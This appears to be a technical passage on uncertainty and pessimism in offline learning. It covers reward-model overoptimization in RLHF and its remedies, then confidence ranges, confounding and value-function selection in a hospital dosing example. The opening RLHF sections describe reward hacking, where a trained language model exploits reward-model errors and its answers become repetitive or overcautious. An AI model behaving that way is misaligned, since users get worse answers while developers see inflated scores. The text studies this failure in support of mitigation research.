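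Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the typical course. At first the answers improve along with the predicted reward. Later the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, for example by becoming repetitive or overcautious. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

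In 2023 Leo Gao and two colleagues measured the effect by using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the gold model's scores diverged from those of the reward model being optimised as training went on.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) attribute overoptimization to missing coverage, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. Training moves the language model towards answers unlike those that people compared. Collecting new comparisons during training helps but is expensive. With a fixed log, either the comparisons contain too little information to avoid overoptimization, or the usual methods use that information inefficiently. Huang and colleagues argue that the theory of pessimism supports the second explanation.

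### A confidence set of reward functions

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$. The features $\phi$ can come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. Around the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$, the confidence set is

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top,\qquad z_i=\phi(x_i,a_i)-\phi(x_i,b_i)$$

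This is the earlier ellipsoid, except that $\Sigma$ contains the differences between the features of compared answers. The radius $\beta$ shrinks like $1/n$ as before, but its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because large reward gaps are hard to measure. For general function classes, *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function whose predicted gaps on the compared pairs have a small total squared distance from those of the best fit, and uses this set for control tasks.

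For a policy with average features $\bar\phi$, the lower bound is

$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi-v)-\sqrt\beta\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi-v)}$$

where $v$ contains the features of a reference answer. Without $v$, the bound would depend on the level of the rewards, which comparisons can't determine, and the penalty could be unlimited even for a well-covered policy.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the plain estimate can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. Their example, slightly simplified here, has one prompt and four answers with two features each. The true weights are −1 and 0.1.

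| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | All but one, against B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | The same ones, plus one against C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | One, against B |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | None |

The comparisons of A with B determine the second weight precisely, but the estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison of B with C. C is better, but B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When B wins, the estimated first weight is the largest permitted value, and A looks like the best answer. Choosing A instead of D loses 1.0, so the average loss stays near 0.27 even in a long log.

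With C as the reference answer, the pessimistic rule chooses D once the log is long enough, even though D has never been compared with another answer. D's advantage over C equals the second weight, which is estimated accurately. A's advantage over C also depends on the first weight, which could be strongly negative.

The result depends heavily on the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference, and here those belong to B. A is the only answer with a guaranteed advantage over B, so the rule would then choose A and lose 1.0 every time. This is consistent with their theorem, because its bound on the loss is large when the comparisons don't cover the difference between the best answer and the reference answer.

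If the reward model is a neural network with no fixed features, this set can't be used directly. Zhu and colleagues give an error bound for nonlinear rewards, but part of it doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate.

### Ensembles of reward models

Early practical work used ensembles of reward models, as others had done with value networks. Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but found that the members of an ensemble can share errors. If every member overrates long answers by a similar amount, neither cautious rule corrects the error. The minimum could also do worse than the average when the ensemble was small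 or its members were too similar.

The minimum can also be misleading because comparisons don't determine the overall level of a member's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one member's rewards doesn't change any comparison it predicts, but that member then no longer affects the minimum. The members' rewards therefore need a common zero, which can be set, for example, by subtracting each member's average reward on a fixed set of answers.

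Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$ that might come from an ensemble. They then imagine an opponent who can replace $p$ with any other distribution $q$, at a price. The price is $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q[\ln(q/p)]$, which is zero if $q$ equals $p$ and grows as they move apart. The reward that remains after the opponent's best choice is

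$$\tilde r=\min_q\bigl\{\mathbb E_q[r]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\bigr\}=-\lambda\ln\mathbb E_p\bigl[e^{-r/\lambda}\bigr]$$

The opponent multiplies the probability of each possible reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards.

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a reward of 2, and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

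| $\lambda$ | Effective reward $\tilde r$ | Average minus variance$/(2\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

The effective reward approaches the average as $\lambda$ grows and the minimum, −1, as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The last column shows the variance rule of Coste and colleagues with a weight of $1/(2\lambda)$, which exactly equals the effective reward when the distribution is normal. The distribution here has two peaks, and for small $\lambda$ the variance rule gives values below the lowest reward from any member.

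Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%.

They also suggest setting $\lambda$ to the weight of the penalty that usually keeps a language model close to its starting point, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. But they acknowledge that the two weights have different roles. How far a developer lets the language model move doesn't indicate how wrong the reward model might be.

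A second derivation, from Bayesian inference, gives the same formula with the signs reversed, $\lambda\ln\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\lambda}]$. With $\lambda=1$, this raises the reward in the example to 1.79, while the pessimistic version lowers it to 0.43. The mathematics therefore gives no basis for choosing between caution and optimism. These results are derivations with one illustration and no tests on language models, so they explain the existing rules but don't show which works best. Shared errors are a problem for these derivations too.

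### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Most training methods don't estimate uncertainty at all. They maximise the predicted reward $\hat r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(x,a)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\lambda}$$

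Because of the exponential, the new model can give an answer far more often than the starting model did. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ratio of the new probability to the old one can reach about $e^{R/\lambda}$. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which limits the ratio to the order of $1+R/\lambda$. With $R=5$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

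Two prompts illustrate the difference. For the first, the starting model writes a certain bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates that answer by 5. For the second, the starting model writes two answers equally often, and the true reward of one is higher by 1. The table shows the share of each answer after training.

| Penalty | Overrated rare answer | Truly better common answer |
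|---|---|---|
| KL, $\lambda=0.5$ | 69% | 88% |
| KL, $\lambda=2.3$ | 0.09% | 61% |
| KL plus chi-squared, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.09% | 74% |

A KL penalty strong enough to suppress the rare answer also holds back the good common one. This helps explain why researchers have criticised the KL penalty both as too weak and as too strict. Miao and colleagues find it too strict, and penalise answers whose internal representations in the reward model are far from those of the starting model's answers. Their distance measure is closely related to the width formula for linear classes. They report that overoptimised answers were outliers across four language models and 15 data sets.

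The chi-squared penalty works because it matches the error of the reward model. Suppose the starting model wrote the compared answers. Let $M$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the gap between two such answers, and let $C_\pi=\mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ measure how far policy $\pi$ goes beyond the log. Write $G(\pi)$ for the true average gain in reward over the starting model and $\hat G(\pi)$ for the predicted gain. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the first step below, and the second holds for any positive $\lambda$:

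$$|\hat G(\pi)-G(\pi)|\ \le\ \sqrt{C_\pi M}\ \le\ \lambda C_\pi+\frac{M}{4\lambda}$$

The true gain is therefore at least $\hat G(\pi)-\lambda C_\pi-M/(4\lambda)$. The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises $\hat G(\pi)-\lambda C_\pi$ has the highest lower bound. Apart from a constant, $C_\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence cannot replace $C_\pi$, because it can stay small when $C_\pi$ is huge. In the first row of the table, the policy for the first prompt has a KL divergence of 5.7 and a $C_\pi$ of about 4,700.

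Developers can also skip the reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO). Under the KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$r(x,a)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Huang and colleagues' χPO modifies this method by replacing $\ln z$ with $z+\ln z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The added $z$ makes the method pessimistic, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the substitution requires.

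With a well-chosen $\lambda$, they prove that the loss against a comparison policy $\pi$ is, up to a constant, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\ln(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $N$ candidate policies, where $V$ limits the reward gaps that the policies imply. As in the general guarantee for pessimism, only the comparison policy needs good coverage, whereas known guarantees for DPO require it for every candidate. The bound is useful for this comparison but not as a number, since $e^{2R}$ is already about 22,000 for $R=5$. The best $\lambda$ also depends on the unknown $C_\pi$. A default value works for all comparison policies at once, but replaces $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ with $C_\pi$.

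### When another model wrote the answers

The chi-squared guarantee assumes that the starting model generated the compared answers, but often other models did. UltraFeedback, a popular set of comparisons, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see. With such data, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't measure coverage.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use disagreement instead. Their method, PEPO, has three steps:

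1. Split the comparisons into $L$ equal parts.
2. Train a separate copy of the starting model on each part, with a version of DPO that slightly shrinks the estimated reward gaps.
3. Give each answer the lowest probability that any copy gives it, after an adjustment that puts the copies on a common scale. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose one copy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. Without the adjustment, the lowest probabilities for each answer are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10, which rescale to 77%, 8% and 15%. The method favours A because both copies give it a high probability.

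There are too many possible answers to list all their probabilities, but sampling makes this unnecessary. The program draws an answer from one copy and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any copy gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the copy it was drawn from. Otherwise it draws again. In the example this takes 1.5 draws on average, and it takes longer when the copies disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could reply "I do not know" after too many failed draws.

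The theorem requires coverage of only the comparison policy and no knowledge of who wrote the answers. However, it applies only to a finite table of prompts and answers, and it needs many copies: 84 for 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible answers each and $\delta=0.05$. The experiments used two or three copies for the main results, and a faster version that combines the copies word by word. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to these experiments, although it motivates them.

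In the experiments, models trained with plain DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got clearly worse. The version with the lowest error on held-out comparisons was not the best one. With enough copies, PEPO's results rose and then levelled off. Using too many copies lowered the results for two of the models, because each copy learned from less data. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, a test judged by another language model.

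| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus imitation of logged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each score comes from the method's best pass through the data, so a developer who has to choose when to stop training could get a lower score. The test also used UltraFeedback, where χPO's guarantee does not hold. Barla and colleagues note that the advantage is smaller when the starting model wrote the compared answers.

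### Choosing among sampled answers

Developers can use a reward model without training the language model any further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest predicted reward. With a larger $N$, there are more good answers to choose from, but there is also more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's usual answers. The reward model can overrate an answer of probability $3/N$ by as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/3}$ without exceeding this average error. The $N$ samples that best-of-N draws include that answer at least 95% of the time. For example, if $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $N=300$, the answer has probability 1/100 and the reward model can overrate it by 0.5. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a rare answer of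 this kind to prove that best-of-N loses at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt N$ in some problems.

Best-of-$N$ makes an answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was before selection, so $C_\pi$ is at most $N$. The inequality from the chi-squared argument then implies that the error grows no faster than $\sqrt N$.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, choose the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead. Their reward model is linear in 2,048 features from a pretrained network. They fitted it to about 42,000 comparisons, based on ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The model also estimates each person's reliability, a number that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula and depends on the person's age, education, experience with language models and other characteristics.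 A reliability near zero means that the person chooses almost at random, and a negative one means that they tend to prefer worse answers. Having to estimate reliability generally widens the intervals for the rewards.

The intervals can be very wide. For two film reviews, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the 95% interval for their difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183.

To test the pessimistic rule, Liu, Lu and Sun had a language model write 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. They scored each rule's choices with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

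| $N$ | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Choosing by lower bound gave a higher score for every $N$, but only by 1–2%, and the table has no margins of error. It also did little to prevent overoptimization, since both methods' scores peaked at $N = 40$ answers and then fell by about 50 points as $N$ rose to 128.

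Liu, Lu and Sun also added lower bounds to three other versions of best-of-N, each with its own penalty. Across all four versions and five values of $N$, the lower bound helped in 17 of 20 cases. The choice of penalty mattered much more than the lower bound. A penalty for answers that differ from the language model's typical ones raised the score at $N=20$ from 253 to 387 without any lower bound.

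### Another model as the judge

These experiments score the chosen answers with a second model. Automatic scoring makes large tests practical, such as Liu, Lu and Sun's, which involved more than 100,000 answers. It can show that a method exploits errors in its own reward model, provided that the second model doesn't make the same errors. But if both models overrate long or confident answers, a method can raise its score by producing more of them.

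Liu, Lu and Sun justify their judge with earlier evidence that its scores correlate strongly with human preferences. That evidence supports using the judge on ordinary answers, but optimisation favours unusual ones, where the correlation may be weaker. In a more convincing test, people would compare the answers that each method chose at the largest $N$.

A higher score also doesn't show that the lower bounds are valid. Liu, Lu and Sun checked this only in simulations, where the true reward was linear in known features. Their 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value in 92–95% of cases. The language model's answers had no true reward to compare with the intervals.

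## When the range misses the truth, and how to check it

Suppose dose 4 is mildly toxic and cures only 45% of patients. The straight-line range for that dose was [0.556, 0.844], so the true rate is 0.106 below the lower end. More records of doses 1 and 2 make the error larger. With 100,000 patients on each of those doses, the range shrinks to about [0.686, 0.714], and the true rate is 0.236 below it. A pessimistic rule would still choose dose 4, because it has the highest lower bound. The hospital would switch everyone to it and lose 5 recoveries per 100 patients compared with dose 2.

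Every line in the set predicts that dose 4 is better than dose 2, but they agree because we considered only lines. A curve with one bend ($c \approx -0.042$) fits both logged averages exactly and predicts 0.45.

### Setting the radius when the class is wrong

An analyst who suspects the class omits the truth can enlarge the radius. For the range to reach 0.45, it must extend 0.25 below its centre, which requires a radius of $0.25^2/26 \approx 0.0024$. That is three times the 0.0008 used for the 2,000 records. With 200,000 records, the required radius is still 0.0024, but the usual radius falls to 0.000008, so the required radius is 300 times the usual one.

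The radius that Xie and colleagues use for problems with several steps therefore has a part that doesn't shrink:

$$\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\ln(NM/\delta)}{n}+39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$$

Here $N$ is the number of functions, $M$ is the number of policies, and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is the approximation error, the largest mean squared Bellman error the best function in the class can have wherever a candidate policy might go, including places the log doesn't cover. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst has to know $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ to set this radius. The hospital can't estimate $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ from the log, because a line fits the two logged averages perfectly.

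Knowing $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ would hardly help here. The best line for doses 1, 2 and 4 together differs from the true rate by 0.042 at each dose, so $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is about 0.0017. Multiplying by 39 gives a radius of 0.068, and the range at dose 4 becomes [0, 1].

### Treatments chosen for unrecorded reasons

The range can miss the truth even for an action with thousands of records. The hospital's trial assigned doses at random, but in ordinary practice doctors might give dose 2 to patients who look strong, without recording that impression. Those patients would have done better on any dose, so dose 2 would look better than it is. The analyst can't detect this hidden confounding from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how the same patient would have done on another dose.

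Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, compute bounds under a limit on how strong the confounding can be. Let $\tilde e(x)$ be the share of patients with recorded facts $x$ who got a certain treatment. Let $e(x,y)$ be the true probability of that treatment for such a patient whose outcome under it would be $y$. The marginal sensitivity model, which they take from the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, assumes that the odds differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

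$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{e(x,y)\,/\,(1-e(x,y))}{\tilde e(x)\,/\,(1-\tilde e(x))}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

$\Gamma=1$ means there is no hidden confounding. With $\Gamma=1.5$ and a logged share of one half, a patient's true probability of getting dose 2 could be between 40% and 60%. The importance weight is one over this probability, so each record's weight lies between 1.67 and 2.5. In general, if $W=1/\tilde e(x)$ is the usual weight, the true weight lies between $1+(W-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(W-1)$.

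To find the lowest possible recovery rate at dose 2, give the 500 patients who recovered the lowest weight and the 500 who didn't the highest:

$$\frac{500\times1.67}{500\times1.67+500\times2.5}=0.40$$

Swapping the weights gives the upper bound of 0.60. When outcomes take many values, the worst case still gives records on one side of a cut-off their lowest weight and the rest their highest, so the computer only has to search for the cut-off.

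| $\Gamma$ | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | [0.38, 0.42] | [0.48, 0.52] |
| 1.5 | [0.31, 0.50] | [0.40, 0.60] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.67] |

These ranges leave out sampling noise, and more patients wouldn't narrow them. As long as $\Gamma$ is below about 1.22, dose 2 is better than dose 1 in every case the model allows. The weights of the dose 2 patients must also average 2, because half of all patients got that dose, and adding this requirement narrows [0.40, 0.60] to [0.42, 0.58]. *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) uses requirements of this kind for patients with many recorded characteristics.

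Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a baseline, such as treating nobody. If $\Gamma$ is large enough and the baseline is one of the candidates, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

One test of this involved hormone replacement therapy. The Women's Health Initiative's observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel randomised trial, investigators stopped the hormone treatment early because heart disease had risen dangerously. One explanation for the difference is that the women who chose the therapy had healthier habits.

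Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure minus an invented bonus for treatment, representing relief of menopausal symptoms. When the bonus was moderate, ordinary importance weighting produced policies worse than treating nobody, while the robust method found better ones for moderate values of $\Gamma$. When the bonus was so large that almost everyone benefited from treatment, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than the ordinary one.

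One suggested way to choose $\Gamma$ is to leave out each recorded characteristic in turn and see how much the odds of treatment change. Except for strong predictors such as age, leaving out a characteristic changed the odds by a factor of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. A policy trained with $\Gamma=1.14$ was safe for confounding up to 1.2 and lost little performance if the confounding was weaker. But comparing recorded characteristics can't show that an unrecorded reason for treatment affects the odds less than age does.

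The problem can become much worse over several steps. With $\Gamma=1.5$ and even odds, the highest possible weight for one week is 1.5 times the lowest. If doctors' unrecorded impressions can change in response to earlier doses, these weekly ratios multiply to about 3,300 over twenty weeks. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) avoids this by assuming that past actions don't influence the hidden facts. That might hold for a patient's income, but not for a doctor's impression of how the treatment is going.

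### Conditions that change after logging

A range describes the conditions under which the hospital collected the records. Suppose mild cases recover at a rate of 0.70 on dose 2 and severe cases at 0.30. The log contains equal numbers of each, so the average is 0.50. If severe cases later make up 80% of patients, the rate falls to 0.38, far below the range [0.46, 0.54]. The hospital can correct for this by reweighting the records if it recorded severity.

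Reweighting doesn't help if the disease itself changes. If a resistant strain lowers the recovery rate on dose 2 to 0.40 for everyone, the old records won't show it. But 400 recent patients on dose 2 would, because their observed rate has a standard error of only 0.025. An analyst can therefore compute the range from older records and compare it with the newest ones. This check only detects changes that have already happened, and only for doses still in use.

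### Comparing many policies on one log

An analyst who picks the best of many policies needs valid ranges for all of them at once. Suppose the hospital compares rules that assign dose 1 or dose 2 according to a patient's characteristics. Each dose had a logging probability of one half, so every weighted reward is 0 or 2. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values can stray from its expected value, gives a margin that holds for all $M$ policies:

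$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 2,000 records and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.061 for one policy, 0.103 for a thousand and 0.132 for a million. The margin grows slowly with the number of policies $M$, but $M$ has to include every policy that could have been chosen, even those the analyst tried and discarded.

Alternatively, the analyst can choose a policy on half of the records and evaluate it on the other half. Only one policy then needs a margin, which is 0.086 for 1,000 records. This margin is smaller than the corrected one when there are more than 40 candidates, but the analyst has fewer records for choosing a good policy.

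*Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints* gives an example of lower bounds failing without either precaution. After the policy search, the bounds from the training data were above the chosen policy's true value, while those from separate test data stayed below it.

When a treatment has many steps, the importance weights grow exponentially and make both margins too wide to be useful. Neither precaution helps with hidden confounding, because separate records from the same doctors share the same bias.

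### Testing the range

The most direct test is to withhold the records of one action, compute its range from the others, and check whether the range contains the withheld result. The best action to withhold is one at the edge of the log, because it lies beyond the remaining actions, as the target action does. Suppose the hospital had also given dose 3 to 1,000 patients. From doses 1 and 2 alone, the range for dose 3 is [0.511, 0.689]. If the true curve is the one that falls to 0.45 at dose 4, the rate at dose 3 is 0.517, which is inside the range, so the range passes the test even though the class is wrong.

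With 100,000 patients on each dose, the range for dose 3 would be [0.591, 0.609], and the test would clearly fail. In the small log, checking the slope is more sensitive. The rate rises by 0.10 from dose 1 to dose 2 but only by 0.017 from dose 2 to dose 3. These increases differ by about 2.2 standard errors, which is a reason to doubt the straight line.

Simulations let the analyst count how often the range contains a known truth. If the simulated dose curve is the line from 0.40 to 0.70, the set's range contains the true rate at dose 4 in about 99% of logs with 2,000 patients. If the simulated curve bends down to 0.45, the range contains the true rate in only about 3%. Simulating only from the assumed class checks the radius and the code but not the class itself, so some simulated truths should lie outside that class.

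Widening the class shows how much the range depends on the class. Allowing one bend widens the range at dose 4 from [0.556, 0.844] to [0, 1]. If the new range doesn't overlap the old one, the wider class must fit the log much better, and the old class was probably wrong. In problems with several steps, a wider range is harder to interpret. Enlarging the class can break Bellman completeness, and the range may then be wider because the Bellman errors are estimated less accurately.

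The strongest check requires new data. Jiang and Xie report that some one-step systems choose a small share of their actions uniformly at random so that the logs remain useful for evaluation. If the hospital gave dose 4 to a random 2% of its next 20,000 patients, it would learn that dose's recovery rate to within about 5 percentage points. If the true rate were 0.45, the result would rule out the straight-line range, but on average 20 fewer patients would recover than with dose 2. If dose 4 cured nobody, 200 fewer would recover, so the hospital should start with fewer patients and stop early if they do badly.

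Assigning doses at random also prevents doctors' unrecorded impressions from influencing who gets which dose. If patients randomly assigned to dose 2 recover much less often than patients whose doctors chose it, the older records were confounded. Kallus and Zhou warn that confounding can return even in a randomised trial, for example when patients don't follow their assigned treatment.

### Intervals for one patient's outcome

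Conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on separate records, needs no correct function class. The thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) applies it to one-step decisions under a new policy. Roughly, the method works as follows:

1. Fit any model of the outcome to part of the log.
2. On the remaining records, measure the gap between prediction and outcome.
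3. Weight each gap by how much more likely that situation and outcome are under the target policy than under the logging policy.
4. Find the gap that 90% of the total weight does not exceed, and use it as the margin around the prediction for a new patient.

If the weights are correct, the interval contains the new patient's outcome with probability at least 90%, for a log of any size. A poor model makes the interval wider but doesn't make it invalid. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the weights, and errors in them weaken the guarantee.

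This interval covers a single outcome, whereas the earlier ranges covered an average. Suppose patients on dose 2 stay in hospital for 10 days on average, and 90% of them stay between 4 and 16 days. With 1,000 patients, the hospital knows the average to within about 0.2 days, but the interval for the next patient is still about 12 days wide, and more records won't narrow it. If the outcome is either recovery or no recovery, the interval usually has to include both. Doctors can use this kind of interval to anticipate bad individual outcomes, but it is a poor way to compare the average effects of two policies.

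The 90% is an average over patients and over all the logs that the hospital might have collected. If 80% of patients are mild cases and the rest are severe, the interval could contain the outcome for 96% of mild cases but only 66% of severe ones. The interval from one particular log could also contain the outcome less than 90% of the time. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) addresses this second problem with intervals that reach the chosen rate for most logs, and the analyst sets the share of logs for which they may fall short.

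None of this works for dose 4, because it has no records to weight. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) states the usual conditions: the logging policy must choose every action with a probability above some positive minimum in every situation, and no unrecorded fact may influence both treatment and outcome.

### Choosing between two value functions

For one-step decisions, an analyst can compare several fitted value functions by testing them on withheld records, because the function with the smaller squared error on enough new records is closer to the truth. Over several steps, this test can fail. In the two-week treatment, the low function had a smaller squared error than the true one, and the ranking would be the same on withheld records, however many there were.

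The earlier correction for this bias relies on Bellman completeness, which a class with just these two functions doesn't satisfy. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, found a way to build a suitable class from the two functions themselves. Their method, batch value-function tournament (BVFT), compares candidates in pairs:

1. Round the predictions of both functions to a grid.
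2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if neither rounded function distinguishes them.
3. For the function under test, average its targets (reward plus discounted next value) within each group.
4. Its loss is the root-mean-square gap between its predictions and these averages.

Each candidate's score is its largest loss against any other candidate, and the lowest score wins.

In the two-week treatment, patients may differ in thousands of recorded details, but the two functions distinguish only three groups: the first dose, the second dose for stable patients and the second dose for weak patients. The true function matches the average target in every group, so its loss is 0. The low function predicts 0.50 for the second dose for stable patients, where the average target is 0.90. This group makes up one eighth of the log, so the mean squared gap is $0.4^2/8=0.02$ and the loss is 0.14.

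If the true function is among the candidates, it passes every comparison, and every wrong candidate is compared with it at some point. Comparisons between two wrong functions therefore don't matter. In the simplified result from *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), only the true function has a loss of zero when the data are unlimited and cover every state and action.

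This doesn't contradict the theorem of Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues that realizability and coverage aren't enough, because BVFT requires much stronger coverage. The log has to cover whatever can follow any state, even a state that no policy reaches. In the example with a million condition codes, the log would have to include outcomes from the other clinic, and with those we could immediately distinguish the two worlds.

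BVFT also needs many records. Rounding two functions to 100 levels each can produce 10,000 groups, and a finer grid produces more. Under its general guarantee, halving the error takes 16 times as many records, compared with 4 times for an ordinary average.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replaced the groups with simple averages. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, gives candidate $f_i$ the score

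$$\max_k\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n f_k(s_t,a_t)\,\bigl(f_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma f_i(s_t',\pi)\bigr)\right|$$

where $f_k$ ranges over all the candidates. The gap in brackets averages zero in every state for the true function, so its score approaches zero as records accumulate. In the two-week treatment, the low function scores $0.90\times0.40/8=0.045$. Nothing is squared, so the variance that misled the earlier test averages out, and halving the error takes only 4 times as many records. The guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly proportional to each other.

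To test such methods, Liu and colleagues built 15 versions of a simulated hopping robot with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of random noise. One version served as the real world, and the value functions from all 15 versions in its set were the candidates, so the right answer was known. With 3,200 transitions, LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. BVFT mostly made the same choices as plain squared error, as we would expect if most of BVFT's groups contained a single record, because the group average is then that record's own target. Choosing was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, since very similar ones give almost the same answer and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

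Usually every candidate is somewhat wrong. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) weight the gaps by the difference $f_i-f_j$ between two candidates. The ideal weight would be the error of $f_i$, and the difference is close to it when $f_j$ is close to the truth. They also subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the difference, so that a very bad $f_j$ can't make a good $f_i$ score badly. They call the method pairwise Bellman validation and prove that the error of the chosen function is at most a multiple of the best candidate's error, plus sampling noise. The multiple can be large or infinite if the log differs too much from what the target policy would do. A second version doesn't require the two to be similar, but it needs estimated density ratios.

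The table shows the average error in the policy value after selection. The last column covers 220 cases from four simulated robots and gives errors as fractions of each robot's range of policy values.

| Selection method | Hopping robot | Hopping robot, poor coverage | Four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, rescaled | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
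| Squared error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

All the newer methods were clearly better than squared error. But on the four robots, even the best one had an average error of 59% of the gap between the best and worst policies, which is far too large for ranking most of the policies.

These tests can't show what happens at dose 4 either. The straight line and the curve that falls to 0.45 make identical predictions at doses 1 and 2, so every selection method gives them the same score on the hospital's log.
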